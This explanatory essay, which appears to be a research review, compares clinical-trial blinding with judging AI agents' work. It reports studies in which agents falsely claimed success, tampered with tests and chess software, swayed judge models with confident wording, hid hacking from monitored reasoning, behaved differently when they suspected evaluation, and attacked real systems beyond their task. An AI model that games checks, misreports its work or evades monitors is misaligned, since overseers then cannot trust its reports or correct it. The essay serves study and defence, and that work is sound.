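Outsiders can check many of an agent's claims more directly than a committee can check an investigator's. The committee may lack what the investigator saw at the bedside, but an agent's complete trajectory shows which files it opened and which commands it ran.

### Why a false report needs no intent to deceive

An agent can file a false report without intending to deceive, just as an unblinded investigator can be biased without lying. Sometimes the agent has received false information. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests on websites altered to make ordinary tasks harder. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to a shop, received a forged message that the request had succeeded, and declared the task finished without checking the order. The report was false, but the agent had evidence for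 it. Four of the six agents that worked from the text of the pages declared completion in at least 99% of the altered runs, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed.

Agents can also report real results as if they came from different work. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, manually checked 256 numbers in research papers that AI agents had written. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. Careless bookkeeping would produce this pattern, though the agents might also have deliberately picked flattering results.

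In OverclaimBench's proof review, some agents that had read a faulty proof restated the wrong step correctly and then approved the proof. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a model may reconstruct a familiar argument from memory instead of checking the one it was given.

Training may encourage false reports as well. Developers often train agents by rewarding runs that appear successful. If the grader can't tell a finished review from a convincing report of one, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that hides it. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Agents would then never learn the difference between finishing a task and saying it is finished, and false reports would appear only when a task became long or tedious. Neither explanation requires an agent to plan to deceive, although some agents have deliberately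 exploited their graders.

Smyth and colleagues did not test these explanations, but OpenAI has blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came later, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Most of the problem therefore remained on these tasks, but the training may still have had some effect, which can't be measured without results for the same models before it.

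## How can an agent win a favourable verdict without doing the task?

Unlike a drug, an agent may learn to influence the verdicts on its work, because developers use those verdicts to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a set of tests, a judge model or a person. If the grader sometimes accepts failures, training also reinforces whatever behaviour got those failures accepted. Developers call this reward hacking.

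An agent handling refunds could win an unearned pass in four ways:

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Altering the measurement | The agent marks the order "refunded" in the shop's records but sends no money. |
| Meeting only the letter of the criterion | The shop counts any refund as a success, so the agent refunds one cent. |
| Writing persuasively for the judge | The agent cannot issue the refund, but its last message confidently confirms it. |
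| Behaving better under review | The agent follows the refund policy only when it expects someone to check. |

### Why training rewards the gap

Suppose an agent cannot complete a refund, and the judge catches 80% of false claims of success. The agent gets no reward if it admits failure or if the judge catches a false claim, but one false claim in five gets the full reward. Training will therefore reinforce false claims and never admissions, even though the judge is usually right.

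Penalties can change this, but only if they are large enough. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn a reward for accomplishing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects that they broke a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays if it brings more reward on average, after penalties, than obeying it. The same reasoning applies to the refund. If a pass earns 1 point and the judge catches a share *d* of false claims, a false claim pays better than an admission unless the penalty is at least

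(1 − *d*) ÷ *d*.

When the judge catches 80% of false claims, a penalty of 0.25 points is enough. If the agent learns to write more convincing claims and the judge catches only half, the penalty has to be 1 point. If the judge catches 20%, it has to be 4. A penalty that worked early in training can therefore stop working later. Baum similarly concludes that more training can make an agent better at evading its monitor, and so less safe.

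Rewarding an agent for admitting failure also narrows the gap, as OpenAI tried to do with impossible tasks. But if the reward is too large, the agent may give up on refunds it could have completed.

This analysis shows when cheating is advantageous, but not whether a particular model will learn to cheat, because training cannot reinforce a false claim that the model never makes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments like Baum's quantitatively.

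### Altering the measurement

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but it tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs. The older o1-preview tried to do so in 36% of 123 runs.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured similar behaviour in programming. The researchers altered the tests for existing problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so agents could pass only by breaking the rules. In one version, the researchers changed a single expected answer, and GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench problems. In another, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, and GPT-5 passed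 54%. On simpler, single-file problems with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by changing the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including code that returned the expected answer for the test without solving the general problem. Protecting the tests from changes would not stop this method, because the code passes them unaltered.

These rates are high partly because agents could pass only by cheating, so they are a poor guide to how often the models cheat on tasks they can solve. The models also date from 2025.

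Some agents have gone well beyond the files of their own task. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's 2026 investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to run in isolation, attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test's evaluator. Keeping payment records out of an agent's normal reach makes a shop safer, but the shop still has to secure them against an agent that looks for a way in.

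### Meeting the letter of the criterion

Cheating is rarer in ordinary tests. Hamin and Edelman searched past evaluations at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for attempts that had passed by cheating. The highest rate, at least 4.8% of attempts, came from a cybersecurity test in which agents were supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a server. Some crashed the server instead, and the grader passed them.

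On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.2% of attempts passed because the agent had disabled checks, and at least 0.1% because it had looked up a later version of the code. On a cybersecurity test, at least 0.3% passed with the help of solutions the agent found online. These figures are lower bounds because the search for such cases may have missed some.

CAISI considers whether the result still measures what the evaluator intended, not whether the agent knew that it was breaking a rule. A judge can therefore decide without knowing the agent's motives. Loopholes are also another source of differential misclassification. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, points out that they make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

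Failed attempts to cheat are more common than these figures suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a judge model to look for them in its own cybersecurity tests, where agents search for a hidden string of characters under set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they did not reliably acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

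Cheating can also make a test's results hard to use. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Smyth and colleagues note that METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks. A judge would also find the results of those tasks hardest to check.

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI found no clear trend and suggested training methods matter as well as capability. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reports on findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A company therefore cannot assume that a cheating rate measured on one model applies to its successor.

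Clearer instructions can reduce cheating. On one set of simpler impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under loose instructions, but in only 1% when told to stop and explain any faulty test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Wording mattered less on the SWE-bench problems, where GPT-5 cheated in 66% of cases under looser instructions and 54% under strict ones.

Letting agents flag a task for a human and stop worked better there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A shop could similarly let its agent pass a refund to staff without counting this as a failure.

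### Writing for the judge

If the judge reads the agent's messages, the agent can influence the verdict without changing the evidence. Advani tested this with customer service runs in which the agent had failed and admitted it. GPT-4o rewrote only the last message to confidently report success, leaving the agent's actions and their results unchanged. For example, it changed a message explaining that a refund needed manual approval into one confirming that the shop had processed the refund.

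Two judge models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%). With so few cases, the true rate for each model could be from about 14% to 39%. A simple program that detects false successes from the words in a run changed its verdict in 10 of 50 cases (20%). Advani does not report a comparison with neutral rewording, so some verdicts might have changed with any new message. Newer judges may be harder to sway.

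A larger test suggests that the effect also occurs when messages have not been rewritten. Advani gave five judge models a mixture of successes, false successes and honest failures. In random pairs of one false success and one honest failure, the judges rated the false success as more successful roughly 70% to 82% of the time, although the agent had failed in both. The judges were not treating honest agents unfairly, because an admission makes a failure easy to recognise. But if a developer used their scores as rewards, training would favour the agent that hid its failure.

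Neither test involved an agent that had learned to persuade these judges. The 24% came from rewriting each message once, with no feedback on which wording worked. Training can provide that feedback over many attempts, so a trained agent might succeed more often. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues (2026) suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, including when a grader favours completing the task over honesty.

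### Behaving better under review

An agent can also earn a good verdict honestly on the tasks that someone reviews and behave worse on the rest. To do this, it has to recognise which tasks are reviewed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

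A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily act on that suspicion, but AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found this effect in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how the choices changed, or by how much, so the figure can't be used to correct a test result.

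Awareness of a test can even make an agent behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good reason, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so mistaking reality for a test cannot fully explain what it did.

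XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to awareness of the test. A shop would face the same uncertainty if its agent did well in a trial period. Adjudication helps because judges can review ordinary refunds after the agent has finished them. If nothing marks those refunds in advance, the agent cannot behave well only on them.

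### How far the clinical parallels go

An agent can mislead its judge by leaving a failed step out of its account, much as an investigator can mislead a blinded committee by not reporting heart attacks. But the committee can often search laboratory results and hospital records that the investigator did not write, whereas an agent may create much of the evidence about its own work and may be able to change the rest.

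Investigators can also respond to incentives, but they do so individually and slowly, if at all. Training can adjust an agent over thousands of attempts, and every copy then behaves the same way.

An agent's writing style could reveal which agent did the work, just as a side effect such as breathlessness from ticagrelor could reveal which drug a patient received. Unlike a side effect, an agent's style can shift towards whatever has earned passes before, so redaction that works on one version of the agent may fail on the next.

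Training an agent on a judge's verdicts is probably most like screening for a drug before any trial begins. A company that screens thousands of compounds for their effect on a blood marker may end up with one that improves the marker without helping patients. Training is a similar search through possible behaviours, and it may end up with one that wins a favourable verdict without doing the task. Drug developers guard against this problem by testing the chosen compound on an outcome that the screening did not use.

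### Would an independent judge solve the problem?

One defence is to give the decision to a judge with no stake in the result and no connection to the agent. This helps most when the agent can't see or reach the judge's evidence. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable problems.

A judge that has to recognise cheating from the agent's work is less reliable, even if nobody has trained the agent to evade it. In *ImpossibleBench*, judge models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the simpler tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench problems.

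Training against the judge can make cheating more common and harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of cheating. In a small training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have shown an improvement even though cheating had increased.

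In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although it comes from a single small run that Google analysed afterwards and did not use in any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

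The same could happen with an outside judge if a developer used its verdicts as rewards. A judge with no stake in the result is less likely to favour the agent, but the agent can still learn which failures the judge misses. Baum argues that better monitors help but lead to a contest in which developers and agents keep adapting to each other. A developer can start this contest without training the agent on the verdicts. Trying 20 versions of an agent and keeping the one the judge rates highest selects partly for whatever fools the judge.

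Developers can instead reserve one judge for measuring the result, keeping its verdicts out of training and the choice of versions. If the pass rate rises with the training judge but not with the reserved one, the agent has probably learned to exploit the training judge's weaknesses. The comparison won't reveal a weakness that both judges share. Advani's two judge models came from different companies, yet confident wording changed the same share of verdicts for each.

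## What should the judge of an agent's work be allowed to see?

Before a clinical trial's committee reviews a suspected heart attack, staff remove clues to which treatment the patient received and leave in the medical evidence. An agent's file is harder to redact this way because the agent wrote much of it. For example, its last message to a customer may falsely confirm a refund but also be the only record of how it explained the shop's policy.

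Blinding could hide five things from a judge, each at some cost:

| What to hide | Bias this could remove | Information it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent or company did the work | Favouring a known name or a related model | Known weaknesses of that agent, which suggest where to look |
| The agent's own account | Treating a confident claim as proof | Its explanations, and what it told the customer |
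| The hypothesis, such as which version should do better | Seeing the expected improvement | Almost none, if the charter defines success |
| Other judges' verdicts | Deferring to an earlier reviewer | Corrections of real mistakes |
| Who gains from the verdict | Leniency towards a client, or severity towards a rival | Almost none, if the charter sets the standard of evidence |

Researchers have tested how judge models are affected by seeing an agent's account of its work, earlier verdicts and who produced the work. The case for hiding the hypothesis and the stakes from the judge rests more on clinical trials, where assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received tended to favour the new one.

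### Hiding the agent's account

Advani tested whether judge models would detect false successes better without the agent's account. Five models judged about 300 customer service runs from τ²-bench, split roughly equally among false successes, true successes and honest failures. One version included the full run, another left out the agent's closing message, and a third left out everything the agent had written, keeping only the customer's requests and the output of the agent's tools.

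Each judge's answers gave every run a score for how likely it was to have failed. A good judge should score false successes higher than true ones. The area under the curve measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of false successes caught against the share of true successes wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging a run changes, so the area doesn't depend on any one threshold.

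| Judge | Full run | Without the closing message | Without any of the agent's prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Removing the closing message raised the average by 0.03, and removing all the prose raised it by less. With about 100 runs of each kind, each figure is uncertain by roughly 0.08 either way, so these gains could be due to chance. Advani also tried a checklist, step-by-step instructions and the task's full specification, but no combination exceeded 0.65.

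The runs did contain usable clues. A simple program trained on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Unlike the judges, it had learned from labelled examples, so the comparison favoured the program. Judges also did badly in a test of personal apps where the agents wrote no closing message. The best judge scored only 0.54 at separating false successes from honest failures.

Advani's rewritten messages showed that confident wording can change a judge's verdict. Hiding the agent's messages does not supply the evidence the judge lacks, and it can remove evidence the judge needs to tell whether the agent asked for consent before changing an order or overstated what it had done. A shop could avoid this by having the judge first use the order and payment records to decide whether the correct refund arrived, then read the messages and rule separately on consent and honesty.

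### Letting the judge inspect the result

Advani's judges were older models that could only read, unlike those in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), which check files or databases themselves. Shi, Wang and colleagues measured how much such checks help in *AJ-Bench* (2026). They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office software. For all but the search tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the end state so that the judge could inspect it with tools.

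The measure, F1, is scored out of 100 and combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of successful runs it passed. With tools, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. The gains were largest for presentations (31 and 25 points) and smallest for databases (2 and 6 points).

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that passed every run would score 67 if half the runs had succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, so choosing a stronger model helped about as much as giving a weaker one access to the end state. Still, the same model did better with tools in every type of task, which is good evidence that a judge should be able to check the result directly.

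### Measuring success outside the agent's work

Sometimes even the finished work does not show whether it succeeded. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. After each change, one of three evaluators decided whether to keep it. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts. The third measured sign-ups on a network the agent could not reach. Each evaluator oversaw three runs of six changes, starting from about 33 sign-ups.

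| What decided | Changes kept | Kept changes that did not raise sign-ups | Average final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 18 of 18 | 56% | 77 |
| Judge model | 9 of 18 | 44% | 87 |
| Outside measurement | 8 of 18 | None, by definition | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement after all 54 changes, so its reports gave no information about which changes helped. The judge model was more selective, but it kept 4 of the 10 changes that did not help and rejected 3 of the 8 that did.

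Park and Choi then gave the agent a task where success was visible in the files, for example as a form with an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. The same judge model no longer kept any useless changes, while half of the changes kept on the basis of the agent's own report were still useless. The judge had failed on the first task because it lacked information, and a more capable judge reading the same files might have failed too.

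The size of the gap means little outside this experiment, which was a small pilot with one agent model and simulated users that followed a formula the researchers had written. The judge had no way to know, for example, how heavily the formula penalised large pages. A judge's experience might help more if the customers were real.

Outside measurement can also reward the wrong thing. In one run, the agent removed email verification, and sign-ups rose. The judge model rejected a change of this kind on the reasonable grounds that it would only add unverified accounts.

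The agent could benefit from the sign-up figures without seeing them. When Park and Choi told it only whether each change had been kept, it finished with 110 sign-ups, compared with 113 when it also saw the figures. A company could therefore keep most of a judge's evidence from the agent, which would also give the agent less to learn from if it tried to game the verdict.

### Noticing what is missing

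A judge with full access can still fail to notice that some of the work wasn't done. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this in AI-written notes of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct version and a copy containing one error. The error was an added fact, an altered fact or a missing one, such as a patient's allergy. Judge models compared each note with the consultation transcript.

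The researchers counted how often the judge scored the flawed copy below the correct one, counting ties as half. Eight judge designs did so for 79% to 94% of added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% of omissions, where 50% is chance. New wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement did not produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves the judge no text to point to.

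Turning each possible omission into a specific question worked better. The judge first listed the facts established in the consultation, then checked whether the note contained each one. One version of this method caught 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

Agents' trajectories may pose the same problem, though the experiment did not cover them. If an agent changes an order without asking the customer, no sentence in its record is false, so a judge asked whether anything went wrong may miss the violation. A better question is "Which message contains the customer's consent?", because it makes missing consent easy to notice. The judge should therefore see the full charter, with every required step listed.

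### Seeing an earlier verdict

Clinical committees differ on whether reviewers should know an earlier verdict. ADVANCE's committee knew the earlier verdict, while the tie-breaking reviewer in the trial of stopping statins did not.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested how an earlier verdict affects judge models that can inspect the end state. Four models judged runs from five sets of tasks, then judged each run again with a note saying that an expert had reviewed it and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note was false whenever the model's first verdict had been right.

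The false note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as required, but then failed the run because of the note's claim that requirements were unmet. The two Claude judges followed this pattern in 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals. They investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Asking such a judge to investigate more thoroughly would therefore not address the problem. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

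Earlier verdicts can also help the judge. Across the five sets of tasks, the note reversed 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts but corrected 30% of its wrong ones. Brown and colleagues attribute about a third of these corrections to better investigation and most of the rest to luck or deference. A one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews cut the harmful reversals to 5% and the corrections to 12%.

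Whether a judge should see an earlier reviewer's verdict depends on what the judge is for. Suppose the two are each right about 80 of 100 refunds, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32, with each right about 16 of those. At Sonnet 4.6's rates, seeing the reviewer's verdicts would make about 3 of the judge's correct verdicts wrong and fix about 5 of its wrong ones. The judge would become slightly more accurate, but its agreement with the reviewer would no longer be independent evidence that both were right. Recording the judge's verdict before revealing the reviewer's preserves that evidence and still allows corrections.

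People face the same problem when they check a judge model's work. Fox and colleagues asked a physician co-author to review several parts of their system. Some items stated a verdict to check, and the physician accepted all 24 of these verdicts. Fox and colleagues call these responses endorsements of a stated verdict, to distinguish them from blind judgements.

The system had graded ten missing facts as critical. The physician graded only one of them critical when judging blind, and six after an unblinded review. About half of the increase came from context that the physician had not weighed in the quick blind pass, so deference does not explain all of it. But reporting only the second figure would have made the system look far more reliable. Anyone who reports that experts agreed with a judge model should also state whether the experts had seen its verdicts.

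### Favouring a related model

A judge model may favour work by itself or by other models from the same developer. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judge models rated agents that handled customer complaints. Each judge most favoured agents from its own family. The preference was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much weaker for GPT-5.

*GAUGE* (2026) compared two judges on the same agents. Claude Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did. On a seven-point scale, this gap was 0.75 points larger than the gap for other agents. We can't tell from this difference which judge was biased, because it would also grow if GPT-5.5 favoured agents from its own model family. Both judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order, so a company choosing the best agent might be unaffected, but one that requires a minimum score could pass an agent that should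 have failed.

Judges may still favour their own work when they are given written criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges simply prefer text they find predictable. Among the most predictable texts, judges still clearly favoured their own work on a programming test, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no preference), but the ratio was only 1.03 on a medical test.

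Other studies found little or no bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adjusted for human ratings of the same answers and for the judgments of models from other families. The remaining preferences were at most 0.035 standard deviations in either direction, and none was statistically significant. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong tendency for leading models to judge answers from their own family more leniently.

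Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that a simple comparison can confuse bias with quality, because models from the judge's own family may have done better work. The *Geometry* study adjusts for this, but it covered written answers, and its result may not carry over to agents. The evidence supports treating family preference as a real risk that varies between judges and tasks and has no standard correction.

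Names alone can also bias a judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judge models scored identical work 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when a label attributed it to the judge itself, raising the average from about 4.5 to 4.9. The work's actual source made no significant difference. Removing names takes almost no effort, so a judge should not see them even if family preference turns out to be small.

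### Blinded double review

Ahmed and Abbas used a more thorough form of blinding to check their corrected grading rules for attacks on agents. Two people independently reviewed 96 records without knowing which model had acted, whether its tool descriptions contained malicious instructions, or how either set of grading rules had classified each record. They answered specific questions about each record, such as whether the agent had taken an unauthorised action, and these answers determined its final class.

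The reviewers agreed with each other on every case (kappa = 1) but disagreed with the written rules on four. In three of these, the reviewers considered the record impossible to interpret, while under the rules it was an ordinary failure. The fourth disagreement was over whether an agent had completed an unauthorised goal or only attempted it. The reviewers had not seen the rules' verdicts, so these disagreements reveal real ambiguities that might have stayed hidden if the reviewers had been asked to confirm each verdict.

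Perfect agreement is less surprising than it sounds, because the records came from only 15 tasks, most showed routine authorised work, and Ahmed and Abbas had already excluded 84 records that their rules could not interpret. Nobody outside the project has verified the reviewers' identities or the blinding. The review's procedure is a useful model, but agreement would probably be lower on messier work.

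Following the guidelines by Kelly and colleagues would make such claims easier to assess. They recommend that researchers report separately whether participants, administrators, outcome assessors and analysts were blinded, and state when blinding was impossible. When people grade the work, the guidelines recommend removing identifying data, shuffling the order and using graders who have no other role in the study. Researchers should also measure agreement between graders and check whether their standards drift. The guidelines cover trials of people using AI, but these steps would apply equally when a person grades agents.

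A grader with no other role is also less likely to know the hypothesis or who gains from the verdict. If a shop pays an agent's vendor for each successful refund, the judge can judge each refund without knowing about the payments. A judge model may also need such information withheld, since its instructions could reveal which version the developer hopes to release.

### When style gives the agent away

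Even after staff remove an agent's name from the record, its habits can reveal which agent it is. One agent may apologise at length, for example, while another checks every order twice. A drug's side effects can similarly reveal which treatment a patient received. Staff cannot always delete these clues, because the judge may need them as evidence. A committee may need to know about a patient's breathlessness to make a diagnosis, and checking an order twice is evidence of how carefully the agent worked.

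Putting every run in the same format removes some of these clues. For their file and database tasks, Shi and colleagues mixed runs from different models and put them all into one template to reduce the influence of each model's style. A shop could also have someone rewrite the agent's messages in neutral language, but this might change what the agent told the customer. To decide whether the refund arrived, the judge can avoid the problem by using only the order and payment records.

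An organization can test its blinding by asking judges to guess which agent did the work. With two agents and equal numbers of tasks, random guesses would be right half the time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* includes a similar test, in which each judge predicts whether it wrote a given text.

A judge who believes that one agent is better may name it whenever a refund succeeds. If that agent really is better, the guesses will often be right even though nothing in the style revealed it. Asking for the guess before showing the outcome avoids this problem. The shop has good reason to distrust its comparison if judges can identify the agent and are also more lenient towards it than an outside measurement warrants. A correct guess alone does not prove that the verdict was biased.

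## How many judges are needed, and which tasks should they review?

A shop that can do only a limited number of reviews of its agent's refunds can have several judges examine each refund, or one judge examine more refunds. People who run trials face the same choice, and Kahan and colleagues calculated how each option affects the errors.

### From one judge to three

Suppose each assessor wrongly counts 10% of non-events as events. If three assessors vote, a non-event becomes an event only when at least two of them make this mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance of that is

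3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two assessors can be wrong, and the second covers all three being wrong. But if the assessors always give the same verdict, they are wrong together and the rate stays at 10%.

Real assessors fall somewhere in between. Kahan and colleagues simulated trials of 1,000 patients in which a treatment cut the event rate from 50% to 41.2%. With perfect verdicts, a trial had an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With one assessor whose false-positive and false-negative rates were both 20%, the chance fell to about 40%. With three such assessors, it was 55.9% if their verdicts were weakly correlated (0.1) and 39.7% if they were strongly correlated (0.9). In trials of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, the correlation between central assessors ranges from 0.50 to 0.83. Kahan and colleagues conclude that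 using more than three assessors rarely helps much.

When nobody knows whether investigators or central assessors are more accurate, one suggestion is to use a panel of one investigator and two central assessors. A team evaluating an AI agent shouldn't give the agent a vote in the same way. On the computer tasks described earlier, qwen3.7-plus claimed success in 90% of its failures. If it voted alongside two judges who each mark 10% of failures as successes, and their errors were unrelated, the majority would mark 17% of failures as successes, compared with 10% for either judge alone.

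Judges can also confer before they vote. Discussion may correct mistakes, but it tends to make verdicts more alike. In the simulations, a large rise in correlation sometimes outweighed a small gain in accuracy.

### Judge models share their mistakes

Judge models are cheap enough to use in large panels, but their errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

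number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. A panel still protects a company that doesn't know which judge is best from relying on a poor one.

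Better models do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judge models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By Kohli's formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40), so mixing companies did not help much either.

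Adding weaker models to a panel made its errors more independent but did not always make its verdicts more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%). The formula used to calculate the equivalent number of judges measures how much independent information the votes contain, which is a poor guide to accuracy when some judges are much weaker than others.

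Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the answer key. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three judge models each repeated 80 or 81 of 84 errors that another judge had made with high confidence. Several people had rated 72 of those items, and they were unanimous on only 10. Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues studied judges of agents' work, where the exact correlations may differ.

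A company can at least avoid counting every vote as a separate piece of evidence. If ten judges each rule on the same 100 refunds, the company has 1,000 votes but evidence about only 100 refunds. In one category of comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found that treating votes as independent produced a statistically significant result in 28% of samples where the proper test did not. In mathematics and one other category, this happened in at most 2%.

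Giving a judge different evidence may help more than adding another judge. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the agent did not use. If both rely on the same outdated source, they will agree and both be wrong. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for factual claims, in which a panel's riskiest acceptances are checked again against evidence. For a refund task, one judge with access to the payment record is probably more useful than nine that read only the agent's messages.

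### Why errors matter more for agents

In a trial with equal error rates in both groups, misclassification shrinks the measured difference but does not reverse it. A company that deploys an agent usually needs the success rate itself, and often has no comparison group. If the true success rate is *p*, the measured rate is

*p* × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate.

The first term counts the successes that the judge passes, and the second counts the failures that it passes by mistake. The second term can put the worse of two agents ahead:

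| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 70% | 60% |
| False-negative rate | 5% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 40% |
| Successes passed, as a share of all tasks | 66.5% | 57% |
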